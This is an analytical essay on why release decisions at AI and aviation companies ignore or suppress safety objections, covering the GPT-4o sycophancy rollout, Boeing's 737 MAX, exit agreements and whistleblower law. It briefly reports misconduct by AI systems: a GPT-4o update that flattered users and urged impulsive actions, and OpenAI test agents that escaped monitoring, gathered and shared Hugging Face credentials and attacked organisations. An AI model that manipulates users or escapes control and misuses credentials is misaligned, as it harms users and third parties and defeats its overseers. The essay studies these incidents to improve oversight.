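| Number of reviewers | Last reviewer is right if she sees only earlier decisions | Last reviewer is right if she sees earlier impressions |
|---|---|---|
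| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 74% | 74% |
| 5 | 77% | 79% |
| 9 | 79% | 86% |
| 21 | 80% | 94% |

With three reviewers, it makes no difference whether they pass on their decisions or what they saw. With more than three, reviewers who pass on only decisions gain almost nothing from greater numbers and can never do better than 80%, while those who pass on what they saw keep improving. This advantage depends on reviewers reporting accurately what they saw, which the research on status reports gives reason to doubt, although raw test results and transcripts are harder to soften than a summary.

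Recording doubts beside approvals has part of the same effect. If the third reviewer approves but notes her bad impression, the fourth knows of two good impressions and one bad one. If his own is also bad, the odds are even and he refuses, whereas without her note he would have approved.

Even a little fresh evidence can break a cascade, because the cascade itself rests on little information. Bikhchandani and colleagues modelled a queue of 1,000 people, each with private information that is right 75% of the time. Without any public information, the probability that they end up in the correct cascade is 0.81. An average of one public signal in the whole queue, no more reliable than one person's private information, raises this to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98.

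An extra approval stage can also make the evidence worse. Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, studied government projects that answered to an oversight board and its auditors. Some project teams thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and began to report defensively. The auditors took this for deception or incompetence and looked harder, which made the teams even more guarded. Anandasivam and Premm found that reports are more biased where controls are weak. Both findings can be true, because some control makes it harder to shade a report, while a reviewer whom the team sees as an opponent gives it more reason to try. MIT Sloan Management Review advises executives to check a status report with other people close to the project, at several levels, which at Thiokol would have meant asking the engineers.

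## Concerns that are raised and overruled

A tester's warning can reach the person who decides on a release intact, and that person can still go ahead. Researchers who study software projects call a decision-maker's failure to act on a reported problem the *deaf effect*. Mark Keil and Daniel Robey coined the term after interviewing auditors who had reported serious trouble in a project and seen managers carry on. Cuellar (2009), in *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, distinguishes three forms: the manager may not hear the report, ignore it, or overrule it.

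Of these, only overruling can be a considered judgement. Yet Cuellar's definition covers only managers who continue "a failing course of action", so it treats even overruling as a mistake. A head of product who rejects a mistaken objection and releases a sound update is not deaf by this definition, and the research leaves out such cases. It can therefore show what makes managers listen to concerns, but not how often they should.

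### What gets a warning heard

Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006), in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, had students play decision-makers who received bad news about a project from an auditor. The researchers varied the auditor's credibility, partly by describing some auditors as tending to "cry wolf". Participants found the warning more relevant when the auditor was credible, and those who found it relevant were more willing to change course. The auditor's gender also affected how relevant the warning seemed.

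*A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007) describes an experiment closer to a release decision. Each of 105 undergraduates played a project leader who had received a report of serious problems and was under pressure from management to put the system into use. They could do so or hold it for further testing. The students took the report more seriously if its author was credible and if reporting on the project was part of the author's job. *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014) reports the same two influences, and also that men perceived less risk than women and were more likely to ignore the warning.

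The tester in the invented chatbot company would probably be taken seriously if she reported an ordinary bug, since finding bugs is her job. Her impression that the model behaves oddly is less likely to be taken seriously, because she has no measurement to support it and judging a model's personality may not be anybody's job.

Giving a reviewer the official duty to object would help, but product teams may come to regard her as an opponent, which could weaken her warnings. In *Collaborative Partner or Opponent*, Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016) ran two experiments in which decision-makers saw the messenger either as a partner or as an opponent. Decision-makers found a partner's warning more relevant, saw the risk as higher and were less willing to continue.

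A good relationship also helped less when the researchers described the options in terms of losses instead of gains. One possible reason is that people take more risks to avoid a loss, and a manager facing a missed launch date is trying to avoid one. The relationship made more difference when decision-makers felt firmly in control of the project. In Cuellar's dissertation, an illusion of control made the deaf effect more common, so overconfident managers may be less inclined to listen and more affected by who is speaking.

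The timing of a concern can also affect whether it is overruled. Sarens and Nuijten (2016), in *What happens when internal auditors experience that managers turn a deaf ear*, review research on the *completion effect*, the feeling that a project is too close to the finish to abandon. A study that compared students with managers found that senior managers had a strong tendency to disregard unfavourable information near the end of a project, which is when final release reviews take place.

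Most of this evidence comes from role-playing, often with students, and the same few researchers appear on many of the papers. Sarens and Nuijten collected 11 real cases, but only from the auditors, who chose which ones to describe. The managers might have remembered them differently.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users then talked to. The new version was markedly *sycophantic*, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as pursuing human approval, especially through overly flattering or agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

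The fault came from several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI trains a model partly by rating its answers and adjusting it to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. For this update, it added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main rating, which had been limiting sycophancy.

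Before release, the update went through four kinds of review:

| Review | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked to it at length | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | No failure that stopped the launch |
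| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users given the new version | Users seemed to like it |

None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this research was not yet part of the release process. A concern about the model's personality could not block a launch as a failed safety evaluation could, and the expert testers' role was advisory.

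OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of what it called the "subjective flags" of a few testers. It chose to launch, starting the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finishing the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

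OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to add tests for sycophancy. It also committed to treating personality, deception and reliability as possible grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. Under that rule the tester's doubt could stop a release, but only if the decision-makers found it convincing.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a later newspaper investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gives a more critical account. According to a summary by The Decoder, the version was labelled "HH" internally and won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for the chatbot's tone, judged it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management approved it anyway, prioritising engagement.

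The two accounts conflict on whether the decision-makers were specifically warned about sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. If so, the decision-makers had a vague warning that they failed to interpret. If the newspaper is right, they had a specific warning about behaviour that OpenAI's published principles discourage, which would be much harder to excuse. Both accounts could be partly true if the team used the word in discussion but not in its formal test results. OpenAI had an interest in describing the problem as a blind spot. The New York Times, which published the investigation, is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it isn't disinterested either.

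### Why the numbers won

The A/B test could not resolve the testers' objection, because people tend to like being flattered. A sound model was likely to get a good result, and a sycophantic one was perhaps even more likely to get one.

Suppose there was a 20% chance, before any results came in, that the update was sycophantic (all figures here are invented). A sycophantic model has a 90% chance of doing well in the A/B test, and a sound one has a 70% chance. There is a 60% chance that testers will say a sycophantic model feels off, and a 20% chance that they will say this of a sound one.

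| Evidence | Chance that the update is sycophantic |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Good A/B test | 24% |
| Testers say it feels off | 43% |
| Both | 49% |

OpenAI weighed users' approval against testers' unease. On these figures, the approval should have made the company slightly more worried. The test was also poorly separated from the training, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up clicks and then used the same clicks to measure whether the training had worked.

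Scores are also easier to defend than impressions, largely regardless of how informative they are. A manager who launches on good scores can show them if the decision is later questioned, but one who delays on a hunch has nothing comparable to show, and the delay looks wasteful if the extra testing finds no fault. OpenAI put the burden of proof on the people with doubts by asking whether to withhold the update "based only on" the testers' impressions.

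The decision was partly defensible, however. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, and it doesn't say how often testers had disliked an update that turned out well. A tester who says that every new version feels slightly off provides almost no information about any one of them. The company also expected the update to be fairly subtle, and it could undo the launch, as it did within days. But a more cautious manager could have asked the testers to spend another day finding out what was bothering them.

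### The security warnings of 2026

In another dispute at OpenAI, two employees made a more definite complaint, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which the Indian newspaper DT Next also carried in full. Months before some of the company's models broke out of their test environments, the employees wrote to top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models while testing how sophisticated they were. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

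The models later attacked organisations including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, draws on OpenAI's review of the incident and dates the breakout to tests in July 2026. One AI agent, a model acting on its own over many steps, found 14 credentials that could give access to Hugging Face and shared them with other agents.

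The objection here was about the testing. Testing is partly meant to show whether a model is safe to release, but the executives reportedly treated the release date as a reason to test faster. A deadline can therefore weaken safety testing even when the testing still takes place.

Some parts of the story are better supported than others. The newspaper's reporters saw messages in which the employees expressed their concern, and others in which staff asked about weaknesses in the software used for day-to-day safety. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures in response comes from the workers, whom the newspaper does not name because they had no permission to speak. Unnamed employees also said that the company always dismissed such questions or acted on them too slowly.

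Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the company takes all security concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them, and had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers found. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some development. In his published remarks, he did not dispute the email exchange.

The breakout doesn't prove that the two employees had identified its cause. Sözcü describes the main model involved as one that OpenAI used only for research, while the executives' reported answer was about models due for release. Better monitoring might have caught the agents early, or it might have covered different tests and missed them. The executives' answer can be faulted, but it is harder to show that a better one would have prevented the attack.

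### When overruling is legitimate

If a company never overruled an objection, every reviewer could block a release. Whether that would be worth the delays depends on how often reviewers raise false alarms and how much damage a faulty release does.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, that a delay causes a loss of 1 unit, and that releasing a faulty update causes a loss of 5. Two testers, one careful and one nervous, each object to 8 of the 10 faulty updates. The careful tester also objects to 9 of the 90 sound updates, and the nervous tester objects to 36 of them.

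| | Careful tester | Nervous tester |
|---|---|---|
| Objections per 100 updates | 17 | 44 |
| Share of objections that are right | 47% | 18% |
| Cost if the company always delays when she objects | 27 | 54 |
| Cost if it never does | 50 | 50 |

The company should follow the careful tester but is slightly better off ignoring the nervous one, although both catch the same faults. The students who discounted an auditor known for false alarms were sensible to that extent. But if a faulty release costs 20 units instead of 5, ignoring the nervous tester costs 200 units, while always following her costs only 84. A record of false alarms is therefore a weaker reason to dismiss someone's concerns about users' safety than her concerns about a button's colour.

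Another option is to check each warning before choosing between delay and dismissal. If a quick check cost a tenth as much as a delay and could reliably separate her real warnings from the false ones, checking all 44 would reduce the total cost to about 22.

Nobody knows at the time of a decision whether an objection is right, so four questions about the decision-maker's conduct are a better guide than the outcome to whether they treated it properly.

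1. *Did he understand the objection?* He should be able to restate it in terms that the objector accepts. OpenAI's account suggests that the testers' unease about GPT-4o passed for a matter of style, and describes no attempt to find out what lay behind it before the launch.

2. *Did he answer it with evidence?* The evidence has to be of a kind that would look different if the objector were right. The A/B test on GPT-4o did not meet that standard. The executives' reported reply about monitoring contained no evidence on the point at all, since a release date explains why a company wants to hurry but not why hurrying is safe.

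3. *Did he record it?* The record should contain the objection in the objector's own words, the answer and the name of the person who decided. Somebody more senior can then review the decision, and the company can later compare its objectors' warnings with what happened. The two employees' emails preserved their side, but a private email is easily lost to everyone except the people who wrote and received it.

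4. *Did he name a condition for reversing the decision?* The head of product might agree to halt the rollout at 1% of users if a second tester, reading a sample of conversations, found the same odd behaviour. OpenAI did watch how people responded to GPT-4o and reversed course quickly, although its account mentions no condition agreed beforehand.

Setting a condition for reversing a decision is useful only if reversing it would still reduce the harm. Restoring an earlier version of a chatbot can limit the harm from a bad update, but it could not undo an intrusion into another company's computers. Similarly, nothing observed after Challenger's launch could have saved the crew. When the feared harm is sudden and permanent, the person deciding needs much stronger evidence before going ahead.

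A decision to overrule a concern can meet all four conditions and still turn out badly. It can also meet none of them and do no harm, which is more dangerous for the company than it looks, because the decision-maker may conclude that ignoring the objection was right.

### What people learn from getting no answer

Each time managers ignore an employee's objection, she has reason to think they are less likely to act on the next one. Suppose she starts out thinking managers could act on any share of concerns from 0% to 100%, with every share equally likely. After *n* ignored objections, her estimate of the chance that they will act on the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). That is 50% at the start, 33% after one ignored objection, 25% after two and 20% after three.

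By the earlier formula, she speaks up if pqB > C. If preventing the harm matters 15 times as much to her as the trouble of objecting, and she is 30% sure that she is right, she will object only if p is above 22%. She will therefore stop raising such doubts after three have gone unanswered. If she is 90% sure, she will stop after 12. Managers who ignore objections thus lose the uncertain warnings first. They still receive the well-documented ones, so they may not notice any change.

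Once she stops raising concerns, she no longer finds out how managers would respond. A new and more attentive head of product might welcome her doubts, but she has no recent experience from which to learn this.

Overruling her with reasons need not do this. If the head of product explains why he thinks she is mistaken, she may become less confident about that particular doubt, which lowers q, without concluding that he never listens. Sarens and Nuijten collected 11 cases in which managers failed to act on an auditor's warning. The relationship between auditor and manager remained intact in some cases and grew distant in others. Sarens and Nuijten stress the value of auditors being clear and outspoken about what they expect from that relationship.

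Employees could draw similar lessons from the experiences of outside researchers who reported flaws to OpenAI. Patrick Wardle, of the Objective-See Foundation, told The New York Times that his team's report sat in the official reporting programme until he contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer, who were responsive. Someone without those contacts would have learned only that the official channel didn't work. Researchers at the security firm Hacktron did get an answer, but the same officer called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths to show the company's weaknesses. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. One of the researchers said that the company had seemed angry with them. That reaction would probably worry an employee more than an outsider, because OpenAI could dismiss an employee.

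Employees can also learn from objections that succeed. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns, other staff had reason to think an objection was more likely to succeed than they had previously estimated.

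## Suppression of concerns and legal protection against it

People suppress a concern when they stop someone from raising it, keep it out of the record, block it on its way to the decision-maker, or punish the person who raised it. An overruled tester can raise the objection again or take it to the chief executive, but suppression takes that choice away.

Ordinary management can look much like the suppression of concerns. Managers dismiss staff, ask them to keep secrets, edit reports and press reviewers to finish on time, usually for reasons unrelated to any objection.

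| Means | Signs of ordinary management | Signs of suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal, demotion or a smaller bonus | The manager recorded the poor work before the objection, and treats other staff the same way | Complaints about her work begin only after she objects |
| Confidentiality and non-disparagement terms | The contract protects particular secrets and lets staff report dangers to the authorities | The contract forbids criticism even if it is true and reveals no secret |
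| Control of what is written down | An editor shortens a report, and the decider can still read the original | Someone removes a warning, and the decider never learns of it |
| Pressure on reviewers | A manager asks when the review will finish, or disputes a finding with new data | A manager links the finding to the reviewer's pay, or replaces her because of it |

### Dismissals that follow an objection

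If a company fires someone soon after she objects, the timing alone proves little. Suppose a company dismisses 5% of its staff every year for reasons unrelated to objections. Anyone who objects has a 0.8% chance of being dismissed within the next eight weeks by coincidence. If 100 people object in a year, there is a 54% chance that at least one of them is dismissed within eight weeks of objecting. Five such dismissals in a year would be much stronger evidence, since coincidence would produce that many only about once in a thousand years. But outsiders usually hear about one dismissal and don't know how many people objected and kept their jobs.

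In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that the dismissal came within weeks of her objection and that she had raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that the decision had nothing to do with her concerns. She denies the allegation. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Sayidali and colleagues point out that this uncertainty is itself a signal to everyone still at the company.

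Some retaliation claims fail in court. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's assessment of nine AI companies, describes the case of a Google sales employee in Britain who reported a manager for making sexual remarks to clients. Google dismissed the manager for gross misconduct and later made her redundant. She alleged that this was retaliation, which Google denied, citing restructuring, and the judge dismissed all her claims. A complaint can therefore be justified even if a later job loss is unrelated to it.

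Retaliation is easier to identify when the employer cites the disclosure as its reason for punishing the employee. In 2021 an employee of the Chinese company Alibaba publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault, after the company had ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba dismissed the manager, but three months later it dismissed her too, for "spreading false information" and damaging its reputation. Her case was not about product safety, but a company could respond in the same way to an employee who publicly reported a dangerous product.

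### Boeing's reviewers and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft as safe, delegates some of its checks to employees of the manufacturer. Boeing paid its "authorised representatives", but they were supposed to represent the regulator's interests. Boeing's 737 MAX passed through this system and entered service in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

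Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in November 2016, at the height of certification work on the MAX, and more than 520 people took part. A whistleblower gave the results to Congress. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), 39% of respondents believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those had experienced it more than once. The chairs of the committee and its aviation subcommittee, DeFazio and Larsen, wrote to colleagues that 29% were also concerned about the consequences of reporting such pressure.

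Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, preferred another figure from the survey, that 97% of employees understood how to report undue pressure. But more than a quarter were worried about what would happen if they reported it, and better publicity for the reporting process would have done little for them.

The survey measured perceived pressure, and not all of it came from attempts to suppress concerns. Respondents mentioned high workload, tight schedules and confusion between their two roles. An overworked reviewer may feel pressured even if nobody wants to change her finding. The published figures also don't show whether anyone approved a design they thought unsafe. Boeing's chief engineer told the committee that the company trained managers in how to treat the representatives, and that the FAA had audited its response and agreed with it. The FAA later sent Boeing two letters of investigation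 about potential undue pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020 (Claims Journal, 2020).

Control over documents is more clearly connected to the crashes. The MAX's new MCAS software could automatically push the aircraft's nose down and relied on a single sensor. DeFazio and Larsen write that Boeing told the FAA at least twice that pilots' manuals and training didn't need to cover MCAS, because it operated only "way outside of the normal operating envelope". On both flights that crashed, it activated within that envelope. Manuals leave out many things for good reasons, but the House Transportation Committee found that Boeing also wanted to keep pilot training short. The FAA did not fully understand how MCAS worked until January 2019, after the first crash.

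Other warnings about the MAX did reach people at Boeing, who failed to act on them. In June 2016 some Boeing engineers questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and their colleagues largely dismissed the concern or did not deal with it adequately. In the summer of 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, warned that exhausted staff and schedule pressure were endangering safety. He recommended a pause in production, but Boeing did not slow down. He retired that August, and after the first crash he wrote to the chief executive, the company's lawyers and every member of the board. A company lawyer discussed his concerns with him, but no board member replied.

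Muilenburg testified that Boeing had examined Pierson's concerns and reported back to him, though Pierson says it never did. There is no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash. In their report, the House committee's Democratic staff nevertheless used his account as a central example of Boeing putting its schedule first. His account is better evidence of how little a company may do about a warning than of suppression, since Pierson could write to whomever he liked.

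### OpenAI's exit agreements

Contracts can restrict what employees say even after they leave. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal certain information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company and can apply even when the criticism is true and reveals no secret.

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. According to Sayidali and colleagues, his refusal put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. He had already earned this share in the company, so OpenAI was not offering him a new payment for his silence. In the earlier condition for speaking up, pqB > C, the agreement added nearly $2 million to C, however good his evidence was. OpenAI backed down after press coverage in May 2024.

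In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The following month, Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements.

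Other companies still enforce such clauses. When Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published a memoir about her time there, its owner, Meta, said she had broken the non-disparagement agreement she signed on leaving. An emergency arbitration ruling forbade her to promote the book or disparage the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Arbitration also keeps disputes out of open court, so other employees may learn little about them beyond the size of the penalty.

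### The case for confidentiality

Companies nonetheless have good reasons to keep some things secret. A report of an unfixed security flaw shows attackers where to look, and a test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain instructions that nobody should publish. A departing engineer could also take valuable research to a competitor.

Secrecy can also make internal discussion more honest. A tester may describe a half-formed doubt more freely if she knows it won't appear in a newspaper. If staff expect leaks, they may stop writing their doubts down, and the head of product will have less information. Colleagues accused of misconduct also have an interest in confidentiality, at least until someone has investigated.

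These are strong arguments for limiting who may receive sensitive information. They don't justify preventing an employee from reporting a danger to a regulator, who can keep the information confidential, and they do little to justify banning criticism that reveals nothing confidential. An employer might defend such a ban as part of a settlement in which both sides agree to stop arguing, but that defence is weak if the employee receives only the equity she had already earned.

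### What companies promise their staff

Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy by June 2026. The Future of Life Institute also scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 features of a good policy, drawn partly from international guidelines and the European Union's 2019 directive on whistleblowing.

| Company | What the public can read | Average score |
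|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A whistleblowing policy | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | A whistleblowing policy | 5.4 |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | 4.7 |
| xAI | A general statement about protection | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | A code of ethics | 0.5 |
| Mistral | A statement that a policy exists | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | Nothing | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | Nothing | 0.0 |

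A company scored zero on any feature for which there was no information, so a low score may reflect secrecy as well as a poor policy. Google's and Meta's scores are based partly on their own answers to a questionnaire.

The averages also hide differences that would matter to someone with a concern. Anthropic scored 10 for letting anonymous reporters and investigators write to each other, while OpenAI scored zero. OpenAI scored 10 for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, while Anthropic scored zero for both. OpenAI and Google have a separate route for complaints about senior executives, but the index found none at Anthropic. Meta scored zero on whether it states that non-disparagement agreements can't prevent someone from reporting a safety problem.

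All nine companies scored zero for checking, for at least a year after an investigation, that the person who reported has not faced retaliation. They also scored zero for measuring how well their systems work, including how often people appeal and whether those who report are satisfied. The Future of Life Institute recommends an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Without such surveys, outsiders can't tell how much staff at these companies trust the internal channels. Open letters and public resignations are a poor substitute because they come from people unhappy enough to act.

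The European Union's code of practice for AI includes, as one example of a healthy risk culture, telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and making it easy to find, for instance on the company's website. Boeing's experience suggests that this would improve workers' awareness of the policy more than their trust in it.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 is a California law on companies that develop the most advanced AI models. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects any employee who reports a violation of its requirements, but protects only "covered employees" when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation.

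The definitions published by FindLaw limit covered employees to those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". These include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and the theft of a model that leads to harm. An engineer who tests whether a model will help to make weapons is probably covered, but a tester who judges the quality of its conversation probably isn't, even if she is the first to notice something dangerous.

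The danger must also be very large. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
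- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that her information shows a specific and substantial danger resulting from such a risk, not proof that the harm will occur. She may take it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, so the law partly accommodates the employers' case for confidentiality.

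Large developers must also let covered employees report these concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director whom the report accuses. A manager therefore can't lawfully keep a qualifying report from the board indefinitely. Boeing's board, however, received Pierson's letters and didn't answer them.

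The law makes retaliation easier to prove. According to the whistleblower section on FindLaw, the employee must first show that her protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then show, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons if she had said nothing. If the evidence on this second point is evenly balanced, the company loses. A company can still dismiss an employee who performs poorly if it has documented the case well, but it will struggle if it starts collecting complaints only after she objects.

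Critics think too few people can use these protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition of a covered employee "unprecedented" and criticises the lack of proper remedies. Courts can, however, award legal fees to an employee who wins and order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues. LawAI adds that the protections apply only to people whose employment contracts are under California law, and that exactly who is covered is unclear.

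### The bill before Congress

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Most federal protections for their employees cover only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as financial fraud, and most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, would forbid retaliation against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or "AI violations". Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that "AI violations" covers both breaches of federal law and a company's failure to respond properly to a danger. The danger would have to be "substantial and specific", but it would not have to meet SB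 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The "substantial and specific" standard has applied to federal employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial guide to the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back and twice the pay she had lost. The bill offers no reward for reporting, unlike the programme for people who report securities fraud.

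The bill is not law. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill in the Senate by unanimous consent. Legal 500 described it as still pending in early November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won majorities in both houses in that month's elections. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

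### Lawful but unwise releases

It can be legal for a company to release a product that its own reviewers think is dangerous. The table below applies the published terms of SB 53 and the federal bill to four concerns. A court might read some of those terms differently.

| Concern | Protected under SB 53? | Protected under the federal bill? |
|---|---|---|
| The company has broken a requirement of SB 53 | Yes, for any employee | Not on that ground alone |
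| A model could help someone make a weapon that kills hundreds | Yes, for covered employees | Yes |
| A chatbot encourages delusions in vulnerable users | Probably not | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| A new version behaves oddly, and nobody can say how | No | No |

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update belongs in the third row because flattery is not on SB 53's list of catastrophic conduct, regardless of how many people it harms. An employee fired for warning a regulator about the update would have had no claim under that part of the law. An employee fired for objecting to an erotic chatbot would probably have no claim under it either.

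The two OpenAI employees who complained about poor monitoring before the company's models attacked Hugging Face would have had a better case, if SB 53 covered their jobs. They could have argued that an unmonitored model might carry out a very damaging cyberattack. The threshold applies to the harm an employee reasonably fears, so it wouldn't matter that the actual attack did less damage. But they would have needed to judge the possible damage before deciding whether it was safe to speak, and a cautious person might well have kept quiet.

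The hypothetical tester is in the last row, and neither law would help her. Legislators could hardly protect every employee who takes a vague doubt to the authorities, since regulators would receive far more reports than they could investigate. Yet SB 53's protections against retaliation would not cover her even if she told only her own manager, who could legally dismiss her for it in most of the United States.

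Company policies can go further than the law. In the AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all scored 10 for protecting employees who report that the company has broken its own safety framework, and for protecting those who report inadequate risk management, which includes pressure to release a product despite a worrying level of risk. These policies cover many releases that are lawful but unwise. However, an employee who relies on them must trust the company to keep its promise even when she is criticising its decision.

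## Who decides on a release at frontier AI laboratories

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a potentially dangerous model and may reject the advice of the company's safety group. Anthropic and Google DeepMind divide the decision differently. Each company has published a *safety framework*, which sets out the risks it tests for, the safeguards it requires and who decides.

The main documents are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems the company was building. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI was still judging its new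 model, GPT-6 Astra, by the existing thresholds in *Path to Astra*.

The frameworks cover only the most serious risks. OpenAI's covers "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities under it: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It removed persuasion from the list nine days before it began releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The hypothetical tester's doubt about odd behaviour would therefore probably never reach the people in the table below unless somebody connected it with one of the three abilities.

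| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests? | Staff in several teams, with outside testers when OpenAI thinks it worthwhile | Staff; outside experts review some of the reports | Staff, with some outside testers |
| Who writes the recommendation? | The Safety Advisory Group | Staff, who write Risk Reports | Staff, who write a safety case |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a person he designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 rules | A governance body that the framework does not clearly identify |
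| Who can overrule? | The board | The board, and on one reading the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Unclear |
| What does the board see? | The process, and any report its safety committee demands | The decision and the evidence, under the 2025 rules; the Trust gets regular briefings | Unclear |
| Does internal use need approval? | Yes, through a safety review | Yes, through a review before deployment | Yes, for large-scale use of models that are very good at AI research |
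| What can a dissenting employee do? | Report a concern, and ask for a summary of the tests and the recommendation | Report a breach anonymously, or make an informal inquiry | Use Google's general reporting channels |

### Testing and the recommendation

OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model. Its staff choose in advance which scores would suggest a dangerous level of ability, and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report and can ask for slower and more expensive tests, such as having experts try to misuse the model.

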